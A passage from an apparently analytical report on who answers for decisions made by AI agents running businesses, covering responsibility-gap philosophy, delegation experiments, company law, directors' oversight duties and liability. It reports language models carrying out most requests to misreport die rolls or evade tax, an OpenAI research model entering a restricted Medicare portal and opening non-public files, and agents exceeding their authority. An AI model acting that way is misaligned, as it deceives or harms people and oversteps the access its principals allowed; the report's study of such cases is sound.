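List argues that organisations can be to blame as well as people. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the company had terrible safety procedures, and one commentator wrote that "the disease of sloppiness" had infected all of it. Yet the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed proportionate to the deaths. List would hold the company itself responsible and penalise it through its assets or its permission to operate.

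This fits the floor cleaner case fairly well. The chain has people who buy supplies, look after safety and maintain the agent, but it never arranged for any of them to read data sheets for new products. Each may have done a reasonable job within a bad arrangement. Blaming the chain has drawbacks, however. Shareholders pay the penalty, and a director who was careless may be glad to see the chain take the blame for her. On List's view, the chain's responsibility is in addition to any its members bear, so both the chain and a careless director can be blamed.

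List also challenges the assumption that a machine cannot be blamed. If a company can be a responsible agent, List argues, an AI that could reason about right and wrong and act accordingly might be one too. But List warns that wanting to close a responsibility gap is not a good enough reason to call an AI responsible, since nobody can blame a hurricane for the damage it does. For high-stakes uses, List would have regulators require AI that functions as a moral agent, an arrangement that transfers liability to someone else, or both. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, and that transferring liability fills a gap only where there are independent grounds for holding a group responsible. Current AI agents can discuss right and wrong fluently, but a company still has no real way to punish one.

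### Answering without having been in control

When a pupil gets hurt on a school trip, the head teacher may reasonably apologise to the parents, explain what happened and change the rules, although she was not there and did nothing wrong. Daniel Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues that responsibility is a flexible practice with several parts, and that answering for something is a different part from deserving blame for it.

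The philosophers disagree partly because they mean different things by "responsibility". Matthias mentions two meanings at the start, that a person should be able to explain herself and that she is a fair target for feelings such as resentment. His argument is much stronger for the second. Someone can accept that nobody deserves blame for the floor cleaner and still insist that the director explain what happened. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether people can take on responsibility for harm done by an AI simply by declaring that they do, and argues that they can make themselves answerable even after the harm has happened.

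Having someone step forward to take responsibility may matter most to the injured customer. But it works only if that person knows why the decision was made and can change something. A director who says "I take full responsibility" but cannot explain why the agent chose that cleaner has told the customer very little.

Peter Königs asks those who worry about responsibility gaps to specify when such gaps occur and why they matter. If the chain pays compensation, explains the fall and changes its purchasing, perhaps the only thing missing is somebody to resent. Königs notes that the philosopher John Danaher once described the problem as a retribution gap, meaning that people want to punish someone and find nobody who deserves it. Victims would differ widely in how much they minded that.

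### Might some gaps be welcome?

Danaher (2022) later argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, that a responsibility gap can even be an advantage. The argument starts from choices in which every option wrongs somebody. The chain may have to close one of two shops, for example, when each is the only employer within reach for several of its staff. People may cope by persuading themselves that the choice was not so hard, handing it to someone else, or making it and living with the guilt. Handing the choice to a machine might remove the guilt rather than move it to another person, but only if people accept that nobody is to blame for the result.

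Danaher's argument has some appeal for anyone who has had to choose between two colleagues. But a manager can make almost any choice look tragic by fixing the budget first. A director who must choose between safe floors and her profit target chose that target herself, and if an agent makes the cut and nobody is to blame, her earlier choice goes unexamined too. Guilt is also useful, because a manager who dreads closing either of two shops has a reason to go back to the landlord or the board and look for a third option. The argument is most convincing when the shortage is real, nobody in the firm created it and someone has looked for alternatives. Even then, the staff of the closed shop are entitled to an explanation.

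### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people sometimes blame someone even when no one is at fault. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame can fall on the human nearest to an automated system, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The title refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

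Air France Flight 447 is one of Elish's cases. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at cruising altitude, stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes and gave less attention to a system that had given them few chances to practise and then handed them control at a difficult moment. Elish chose cases that illustrate the pattern, so they don't show how common it is.

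The store manager is in the same position. The chain's records show her name, the date and the word "approved", but not that she had 60 lines to read or that her span of control had doubled. Most of Anthropic's testers let an obviously dangerous command through, and a mistake that most people would make is weak evidence that any one of them was careless.

Managers can also blame the AI for their own choices. A manager who wanted to cut the safety budget all along can say that the AI made the decision.

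### The right to decide and the power to decide

The store manager's position fits a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Real authority tends to belong to whoever has the information.

In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the boss knows the projects, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate does, she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because choosing blindly would be worse. The subordinate therefore makes the real decision with probability

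(1 − E) × e

Suppose a store manager who draws up her own budget understands the options 80% of the time, and her assistant understands them 50% of the time. The assistant has real authority over 10% of decisions. Now suppose an AI agent prepares the budget and understands the options 95% of the time, while the manager, who has stopped working through them herself, understands them only 10% of the time. The agent has real authority over about 86% of decisions. The manager's formal authority has not changed, and she still signs every budget.

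This can be a good bargain for her. Let B be the value of her favourite project and α the chance that the subordinate's favourite is equally good for her (otherwise it is worth nothing to her). Before she subtracts the cost of her own effort, she can expect

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

| Who prepares the budget | Subordinate's real authority | Value to the manager if α = 0.9 | Value if α = 0.5 |
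|---|---|---|---|
| The manager, with an assistant | 10% | 0.89B | 0.85B |
| The AI agent | 86% | 0.87B | 0.53B |

A manager loses almost no value and saves most of her effort when the agent's aims closely match hers, but she loses more than a third of the value when they match poorly. An agent whose only goal is quarterly profit has a low α for a manager who also cares whether customers get hurt.

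Aghion and Tirole also give bosses a reason to hold back, since employees whose proposals are often rejected stop looking for good ones. An AI agent presumably doesn't get discouraged, so the main drawback of checking its work is the time it takes the manager. But in their model an overloaded boss also loses real authority, and a chain overloads its managers when it gives each of them more shops because AI has lightened the job.

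If blame should follow control, most of it belongs with the person who set the target and decided how many budgets each manager had to approve. In the safety case, that person is the director, whose name isn't on the shop's budget.

### Vague goals make cheating easier

People may also behave worse when they can leave the details to a machine. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in 13 experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the first, 597 Americans saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported. The true total was worth 35 cents, but claiming ten sixes paid 60. Some reported the rolls themselves, while the rest instructed a simple program to report for them. A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results.

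| How people made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number, such as "if 2, report 2" | about 75% |
| Picked a set of examples for the program to imitate | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that cheating is morally uncomfortable, but less so when people don't have to spell out the lie. A person who writes "if 2, report 6" can see what she is doing, whereas turning a dial towards profit only expresses a preference. The 15% probably exaggerates the difference somewhat, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating, and people may choose the middle of a dial without much thought.

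In a later experiment, people wrote instructions in ordinary language, as they would for an agent today. About a quarter asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as among people who wrote rules, and they asked humans to cheat about as often as they asked machines. Human assistants carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating in the die task and a second task about evading tax, although refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

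Those models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are now old. Current ones differ, so a director can't assume that her agent will object as a decent employee might. In CoffeeBench, for example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused the sham sales that other models often accepted.

Delegation can make people more selfish or more cooperative. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that groups cooperated more, and more often avoided a shared loss, when their members let artificial agents play for them. A person who commits to a fair strategy in advance can't abandon it when tempted. The effect of delegation seems to depend largely on what the person has to specify beforehand.

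### Are people less angry at an algorithm?

Outrage often pushes a board or a newspaper to start asking questions. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2022), Bigman, Wilson and colleagues had people read about a technology company that hired almost no women because of biased scores at the first stage of selection. Some read that a personnel specialist had given the scores, others that an algorithm had.

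| Average rating out of 100 | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage at the discrimination (770 people) | 61 | 73 |
| Outrage at the company's hiring before any mention of discrimination (458 people) | 24 | 11 |
| Outrage at the company's hiring afterwards (same people) | 65 | 60 |
| Company liable for intentional discrimination (225 men) | 49 | 67 |

People were less outraged because they thought the algorithm was less prejudiced than a person. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, the difference in outrage was larger for those who said they knew more about AI, so ignorance of the technology doesn't explain it. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm, rather than a person, favoured women.

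The results are less helpful to companies than they first appear. In the third row, the difference between 65 and 60 is small enough to be chance, so the company that used an algorithm did not escape anger in the end. The liability question concerned a kind of lawsuit that requires proof of intent, and participants who doubted that an algorithm could intend anything were arguably applying the rule correctly. All the participants were bystanders judging an invented case. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) found in four studies with 1,252 people that participants attributed more sexism to an algorithm than to a human for the same act.

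In one variation, Bigman and colleagues told people that the algorithm came from a company known for treating women badly, and people were as outraged as they were at a human culprit. When the company was said to have a good record, outrage fell well below that level. People's anger depends partly on what they know about the humans behind the system. In the case of the safety cut, a local newspaper report that "AI error led to fall" will probably provoke less anger than one that describes the director's instruction to find £6,000 a shop.

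### What this means for an AI manager's targets

The instruction "Raise profit by £6,000" is similar to the dial in the die experiment, because the director can give it without picturing a wet floor. She could instead list what the agent may cut to reach the figure, such as advertising, overtime and packaging. She would then have to write down that it may cut safety spending, and few directors would do that. The list also gives the injured customer's lawyer, or the board, a record of what the director chose.

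Prohibitions should be specific. Köbis and colleagues added various warnings to the models' instructions, and a general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on three of the four models in the die task. The most effective warning forbade the exact act ("you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances") and came at the end of the user's own instructions. The equivalent here is "do not reduce spending on floors, drains, fire doors or lighting". Newer models may have less need for such a warning, but it adds only one line to the instructions.

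A rule that the agent must spend a fixed amount on safety is easy to enforce, but the agent can meet it by spending the full amount on warning signs without servicing the drains. A rule that each drain must have been serviced within the past three months is harder to evade.

None of this helps if the target can't be met. If a shop can honestly save only £3,600, an agent required to save £6,000 will look for the other £2,400 wherever the list is vague. The director needs to tell the agent that it may report £3,600 as the most it can find, and then accept that answer.

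## Does the law allow a company to run without human managers?

A company can already let AI agents do almost all of its managing, but it generally can't make one a director. Handing over the work doesn't release the directors from overseeing it or the company from paying for any harm that results. These legal questions of who may hold office, who owes the company duties and who pays for harm are narrower than whether a director deserves blame, which depends on what she knew and chose.

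### Who may hold office

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages a corporation's business or directs the people who do, and each director "shall be a natural person", meaning a human. Britain's Companies Act 2006 is a little looser because it lets one company serve as a director of another, as long as at least one director is human. An AI is neither a human nor a company, so the chain of 40 shops could not put one on its board in either place.

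These rules restrict who can hold the title but place few limits on who does the work. A Delaware corporation needs only one director, who could set a few limits and leave AI agents to choose prices, hire staff and place orders. Delaware's section on officers, such as the chief executive, doesn't repeat the words "natural person", though its wording implies that a person of some kind holds each office.

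In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, Rhee (2024) considers a future in which the law gives a self-aware AI legal personhood, as it once did for companies. The AI could then be a director or manager in its own right. No American state has granted an AI personhood, and several have ruled it out.

### A company with no people in it

The law gives limited liability companies (LLCs), a flexible American form of business, more room to operate without human managers. An LLC's members own it, and its operating agreement sets out how it makes decisions. The law professor Shawn Bayern noticed that this agreement can refer to almost anything, including the output of a program. In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, Bayern (2016) argues that software could therefore exercise many of the private rights of a legal person without being one. The LLC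 would own the shop and sign the lease, and its agreement would bind it to the software's decisions.

The founder still has to leave. In the simplest version, the founder signs such an agreement and then resigns as the LLC's only member. Another version never leaves a company without a member:

1. The founder sets up two LLCs, A and B, each with an agreement that puts software in control.
2. A becomes a member of B, and B becomes a member of A.
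3. The founder withdraws from both.

Each company now has a member, but no human being belongs to either.

Under the model statute that many states have followed, an LLC normally dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. The lawyer Matthew Scherer has argued that a memberless LLC isn't viable under American law, but he accepts that an AI could effectively control an LLC. Other critics expect judges to find some way to block AI-controlled companies, either because the idea is too far from legal experience or because judges fear what autonomous machines would do. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) rejects these objections.

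Bayern's best reply, in a short version of the argument for Oxford Law Blogs (2019), is that removing the last human member makes little difference. Everyone agrees that an LLC can have a single member. If that member has promised by contract never to change the operating agreement, the software has as much control as it would in a company with no members.

That seems right, and it makes the memberless company less important than it sounds. No court appears to have ruled on one. A founder would also face rules outside company law. The American tax authority requires an individual's name before it issues a business tax number, and banks normally have to identify a person who controls the company. One cooperative human solves all of these problems. Andon Labs didn't need a loophole to put Luna in charge of a shop, because its founders signed the lease.

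Several states do not require a human to oversee an LLC's operations, according to scholars of AI and law writing for Technical.ly. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) describes states that changed their company law to accommodate businesses run entirely by computer code. Wyoming's 2021 law, for instance, allowed a company to be "algorithmically managed". The law professor Lynn LoPucki worries that companies without human controllers would do best in crime, because the police would have nobody to arrest. LoPucki also doubts that any one state could stop them, since a company can easily move its registration to another.

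### Bills against AI managers

Other legislators want to bar AI from holding company office. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, a 2025 bill, would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and prohibit them from obtaining legal personhood. The roles it would close to them include officer, director, manager and spouse, according to an analysis by the Ohio Legislative Service Commission. The bill's sponsor, Thad Claggett, told News From The States that courts need to be able to say "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind".

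The Ohio House of Representatives' official page for the bill, *House Bill 469*, lists three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025, and no vote. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, spoke for the bill, and TechNet, a technology industry group, spoke against it. Claggett himself chairs the committee, which still had eight AI bills before it in November 2026, according to Ford (2026) in *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline*. Bills that have not passed when the two-year session ends at the close of December will lapse. Ford expected none of the AI bills to pass in time, as did Trau (2026) in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*.

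| State | Effect on AI | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Could not be a person, officer, director or manager | In committee; likely to lapse at the end of December 2026 |
| Missouri | Could not be a person, officer, director or manager | Died when the 2026 session ended |
| Idaho, North Dakota, Utah | Cannot be a legal person | Law since 2022, 2023 and 2024 |
| Tennessee | Does not count as a "person" in state law | Law since April 2026 |
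| Oklahoma | Could not be a legal person | Passed the House by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 |
| South Carolina, Washington | Could not be a legal person | Pending in June 2026 |
| Kentucky | Could not be a person, or a shield from criminal liability | Proposed in September 2026 |

Most of these entries come from The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). That essay, published in June, still listed Tennessee's bill as pending, but the legislation tracker FastDemocracy records that it became law on 28 April. The Kentucky entry comes from *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

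Missouri's bill was the most similar to Ohio's. The text published by the Missouri House of Representatives would have barred AI from serving as an officer, director or manager or in any "similar role". A committee backed a revised version by ten votes to none, but the bill did not advance further. Ungovr, a legal tracker, attributes the failure of Missouri's broader AI bills to pressure from the Trump administration and fears of losing almost $900 million in federal broadband money.

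The Regulatory Review's essay objects that these laws settle a scientific question permanently. None of them expires or provides for a review if the evidence on AI consciousness changes. That is a fair criticism of the declarations about sentience, but a ban on AI directors doesn't depend on those declarations. A legislature could adopt such a ban simply because an AI can't pay damages or go to prison.

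It is less clear what such a ban would change. An AI already can't be a director in Delaware, so Ohio's bill would mainly extend the ban to officers and the formal managers of LLCs. A firm could comply by giving a human the title and having that person accept whatever the agent proposes. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bill would regulate formal authority but not real authority. Missouri's phrase "similar role" might have covered more, but a court would have had to decide whether an agent that orders stock and writes the rota holds a role or is just equipment.

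### An AI on a board and an AI in a cabinet

Kazakhstan and Albania have given AI systems high office, at least in name. In October 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, the Kazakh sovereign wealth fund, announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that its board had a "digital independent member" with voting rights. The system, called SKAI, draws on the fund's internal rules and on board decisions since 2008. According to Marabai's *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025), it can vote on strategic and financial matters. SKAI later took part in a meeting that reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of the year (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*).

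Samruk-Kazyna's own list, *Board of Directors*, names seven people, including the country's prime minister as chair, and then SKAI. If all seven vote, SKAI can affect the result only when they split four to three. Fergana News asked whether the appointment was a publicity stunt. Even if SKAI has a real vote, it would not be accountable for it, so the prime minister and the other members would have to defend any decision its vote changed.

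In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI called Diella as a minister for public procurement. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions about government contracts and make them free of corruption. But the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a person still held the legal power and had to answer for its use. In December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors had the head of the state agency that built Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Even when software awards contracts, the people who choose the software, its instructions and the companies that maintain it can still take bribes.

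### The duty to oversee

Directors also owe their company duties, which they can't pass to a machine. Delaware's duty of oversight comes from a line of court decisions named after Caremark, a health-care company that paid about $250 million in the 1990s over illegal payments to doctors. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. In 1996 the court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention. Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, Delaware's Supreme Court said directors breach the duty if they fail to set up any such system, or if they set one up and then knowingly fail to monitor it.

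Shareholders rarely win these cases, because they have to show bad faith, and a board that tried and did badly has usually met its duty. But in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a case go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after three people died in a listeria outbreak linked to the company. According to the complaint, managers had received repeated warnings of contamination, but the board had no committee or regular procedure for hearing about food safety. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so its board had to make some effort to find out whether it was safe. In 2023 a Delaware judge ruled in a case about McDonald's that officers owe a similar duty within their own areas and must report serious warning signs upwards.

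If the chain of 40 shops were a Delaware corporation and let an agent decide what to do about contaminated baby formula, a board that had arranged no reports about recalls would be much like Blue Bell's. If the agent wrote a monthly report on its own recalls, the board would have some kind of reporting system, but the directors would learn only what the agent included.

Independent checks would tell the directors more, but would also expose them to more liability. A director who reads that the agent makes ten bad food-safety decisions a week and does nothing has knowingly ignored a warning, while one who saw only a reassuring average has not. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise directors not to look too closely. The first half of the duty limits how far a board can follow that advice, because directors who look at nothing have no monitoring system.

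Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. An AI is not one of these people, but its output might count as a company record. If a finance director presents the AI's report as her own, the other directors can probably rely on her. This protects the board, but the report is no more reliable unless she has checked it.

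British judges have expected directors to understand more about the work they delegate. Barings, a London bank, collapsed in 1995 after a trader in Singapore, Nick Leeson, hid enormous losses. A court later disqualified three of its former directors, ruling that directors may delegate work but must still supervise it and know enough about the business to do so. The Barings directors had accepted profits they could not explain. A director who lets an AI agent run purchasing because the margins look good, but can't explain how it chooses suppliers, would be in a similar position.

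### What a signature on the accounts certifies

American law makes two officers answer personally for a listed company's accounts. After frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and the finance chief to sign a certificate with every quarterly and annual report. Among other things, they certify that:

- they have reviewed the report;
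- as far as they know, it contains no material falsehood and presents the company's finances fairly;
- they are responsible for internal controls, have designed them so that important information reaches them, and have evaluated how well they work;
- they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses in those controls, and about any fraud by managers or by staff who work on them.

An officer who knowingly signs a false certificate can face up to ten years in prison, or 20 if the act was wilful.

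Chief executives have never prepared the figures themselves. In many companies, they rely on each division's managers to sign for their own part of the accounts. If an agent prepares the accounts of all 40 shops, the area managers either sign for numbers they did not produce or stop signing. The agent can generate a statement that the figures are complete, but nobody can prosecute the agent if the figures are incomplete.

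The certificate's statement about the figures covers only what the officer knows, so an officer who knows less can more easily sign it honestly. Richard Scrushy, the chief executive of HealthSouth, was the first to stand trial under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. His company had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion, and five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. Scrushy said that they had hidden the fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

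The statement about controls is harder to sign in ignorance. A finance chief who has never tested how the agent estimates unbilled costs can truthfully say that she knows of no error in them, but not that she has evaluated the controls over them. When AI prepares the accounts, she is therefore mainly vouching for the checks: that someone matches the ledger to bank statements, recalculates a sample of the estimates and traces entries back to documents. Tracing entries would matter a good deal, given how often AI models cited the wrong documents in FinBalance. If nobody does any of these checks, the certificate is false even if every figure is right.

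Executives can also lose money without having done anything wrong. Under rules the American securities regulator adopted in 2022, a listed company that corrects its accounts must take back bonuses that executives would not have received on the correct figures, whether a person or an agent made the mistake.

### Named managers in British finance

Britain has gone further in finance by requiring responsibility to be assigned to individual managers in advance. Its Senior Managers regime has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most financial firms. A regulator must approve each senior manager, and a written statement sets out the parts of the business that manager is responsible for. When a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible for that area if it shows that the manager did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent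 it.

The regime reduces the problem of many hands because a bank must decide in advance who is responsible for what. It also gives managers some protection against becoming moral crumple zones, since a manager who took reasonable steps is not liable. A case about ordinary software shows how the regime might apply to AI. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620. He had relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready, without making sure that the bank checked them well enough. A manager who relies on an AI company's test results could make the same mistake.

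How much a manager has to understand about an AI is still unclear. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised regulators for a "wait and see" approach to AI, according to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*. It asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how far senior managers are accountable for harm caused through AI and what level of assurance they need, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*.

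In its April response, the FCA emphasised its existing 2024 statement on AI, which applies its general consumer rules and the Senior Managers regime to firms that use AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The law firm Linklaters notes in *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* that the industry has generally supported the British approach of regulating AI sector by sector.

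The FCA has a point, because "reasonable steps" can adapt to new technology more easily than a list of required tests. But the phrase leaves a bank manager unsure whether she can let an AI agent handle refunds now. She can if sampling and a spending limit are enough, but if she must be able to explain each refusal, she probably can't use a language model without a person to check its reasons. A firm that guesses wrongly will find out from an enforcement case several years later. The regime doesn't cover shop chains, though their boards could write similar statements for their own managers.

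### Who pays for what an AI does

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, such as an estate agent who sells a house. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense, because it is not a legal person and can't agree to take on duties. The American Law Institute's summary of agency law, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. When a company's AI agent orders 1,000 toilet seat covers, the order is legally the company's. Under a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, programs can form a binding contract even if no human looked at it.

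The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in 2024. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrote that a passenger could claim the discount after buying the ticket. Another page on the airline's website stated the opposite, and Air Canada refused to pay. It argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

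A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but a later ruling and a statute take the same approach. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg treated a post by the chatbot Grok as a statement by xAI, the company behind it, and ordered xAI to stop spreading the post's false claim about the funding of a campaign group. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they were careful or that something else caused the injury.

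The supplier may be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American lawsuit about software that screens job applicants, a judge ruled in 2024 that Workday could count as an agent of the employers who used its product, and in 2025 she let the case continue on behalf of many applicants. The ruling treated Workday, a company that people can sue, as the possible agent, rather than its software. For the customer who slipped in the shop, the chain would normally pay first and then try to recover some of the money from its AI supplier, though their contract probably limits how much the chain can claim.

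Treating an AI as an instrument is harder when a case depends on what somebody knew. In 2017 a fault on Quoine, a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange, led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the deals, and B2C2, the trading firm that had profited, sued. The result depended partly on whether B2C2 had known that the other side was making a mistake. Because B2C2's program only followed its programmer's instructions, Singapore's highest court looked at what he had in mind when he wrote it. B2C2 won in 2020. Nobody writes the instruction for a particular deal made by an AI agent, so a court would probably have to ask what the person who set the agent's goal and limits knew or should have known.

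A similar difficulty arises when an agent exceeds its authority. If a shop assistant with no power to hire offers someone a job, the employer can often refuse to honour the offer, unless it had made the assistant appear authorised. Claudius had no authority to hire when it tried to recruit a security guard. The law is less settled on whether a company can rely on a limit hidden in an AI's instructions, and a company that presents the AI to the public as its manager will find it hard to argue that it can.

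Attributing the harm to the company also helps a victim only if the company has money. Suppose an LLC run by software has £10,000 in the bank and no insurance, and it causes £100,000 of harm. The victim can recover at most £10,000. Human owners normally aren't liable for an LLC's debts either, but they often have a reputation to protect and might put in more money to save the business. A company with no human members has no such owners. This seems a stronger reason to forbid these companies, or at least to require them to carry insurance, than any theory about whether their software is conscious.

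### The breach that Australia learned of late

Victims can't ask anybody to pay or explain unless they know that something happened. On 18 June 2026, a research model belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told Services Australia, the government agency concerned, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The model had opened both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the model had reached the records of individual patients.

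Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). The delay was a separate failure from the breach. An agent can get into a system even if its developer took precautions, but people decide when to tell the system's owner. Either OpenAI's monitoring was so poor that it did not notice the intrusion for weeks, or it noticed and somebody chose to wait. In both cases, the agency lost 84 days in which it could have closed the gap and checked whether anyone else had used it. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and text messages that reveal delays inside the government too.

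Laws on data breaches don't fit this situation well. They generally require the organisation that held the data to report a breach, because legislators assumed the intruder would be a criminal who would never report it. In the European Union, for example, an organisation has 72 hours to tell the regulator once it knows that someone has accessed personal data it holds. It can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed, and the duty may not apply if the files contained no personal data.

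The same thing could happen on a smaller scale in the chain of 40 shops. An agent looking for cheaper stock might guess the web address of a supplier's private price list and download it. The supplier would probably never find out unless the chain told it. The chain could promise in its contracts to report such intrusions within three days of discovering them, but it would also need someone to read the agent's logs often enough to notice them.

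## How can authority be divided so that someone stays answerable, and will firms keep to it?

A firm is unlikely to keep a promise to report an AI agent's intrusions within three days unless a specific person is assigned to read the agent's logs. Firms assign such jobs in a written delegation of authority. The delegation needs to be more explicit for an AI agent than for a new area manager, because the firm can't rely on the agent to recognize when an unusual order needs a second opinion.

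### Two tests for each decision

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published official guidance on this, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). In MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the government called it the first comprehensive guide in the world for firms that use AI agents. Compliance is voluntary, but firms remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

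The framework lists many sources of risk, such as access to personal data. For a chain of shops, the two most important tests are how much harm a wrong decision could do and whether anyone can reverse it. An agent can move a meeting it booked at the wrong time, but it can't take back an email it sent to a supplier.

A simple formula combines the two tests. Let p be the chance that a decision is bad, r the chance that a reviewer recognises a bad one, L the loss if the decision stands, and v the share of that loss the firm can recover by undoing it. A review beforehand saves p × r × L on average, while the same review afterwards saves only p × r × v × L. Asking first is therefore worth this much more:

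p × r × L × (1 − v)

Suppose 1% of decisions are bad and the reviewer recognises 70% of those.

| Bad decision | Loss if it stands | Share recoverable | Extra value of asking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering £400 of washing powder too much | £400 | 90% | £0.28 |
| Moving £20,000 to the wrong repair budget | £20,000 | 95% | £7 |
| Paying £20,000 to a fraudulent supplier | £20,000 | 10% | £126 |

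If holding up work makes asking first cost £10 more than checking afterwards, only the payment justifies the extra cost. The budget transfer involves the same sum, but the chain can move the money back until somebody spends it. A check six weeks later may therefore recover nothing.

The loss has to include harm to other people. A court may award back pay to a shop assistant whom the chain wrongly dismissed, but she may have lost her flat in the meantime. A chain that counts only its own costs will underestimate how much harm dismissals do and how hard they are to reverse.

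One of the framework's case studies applies both tests. Dayos, a business software company, scored each type of internal IT request by severity and reversibility, and asked whether a person could realistically review every step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection later. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports that the agent saves $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates. The case therefore shows that a firm can run such a scheme, but doesn't show that it prevents harm.

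### A delegation table for the 40 shops

The limits below are illustrative, and a real chain would base them on its own past losses.

| Decision | What the agent may do alone | What triggers a human decision | Named owner | Record kept | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly schedule | Publish a rota that obeys every rest rule and fits the wage budget | No rota satisfies every rule; a worker objects; the week has a public holiday | Store manager | Forecast, rules applied, each change and who asked for it | Reissue the rota before the shift; afterwards, pay for lost hours |
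| Stock order | Order up to £5,000 at a time and £30,000 a week per shop from approved suppliers | A larger order; a new supplier; a safety notice; twice the usual quantity | Area manager; operations director above £5,000 | Sales figures, supplier's quote, any approval | Cancel before dispatch; return the goods or move them to another shop |
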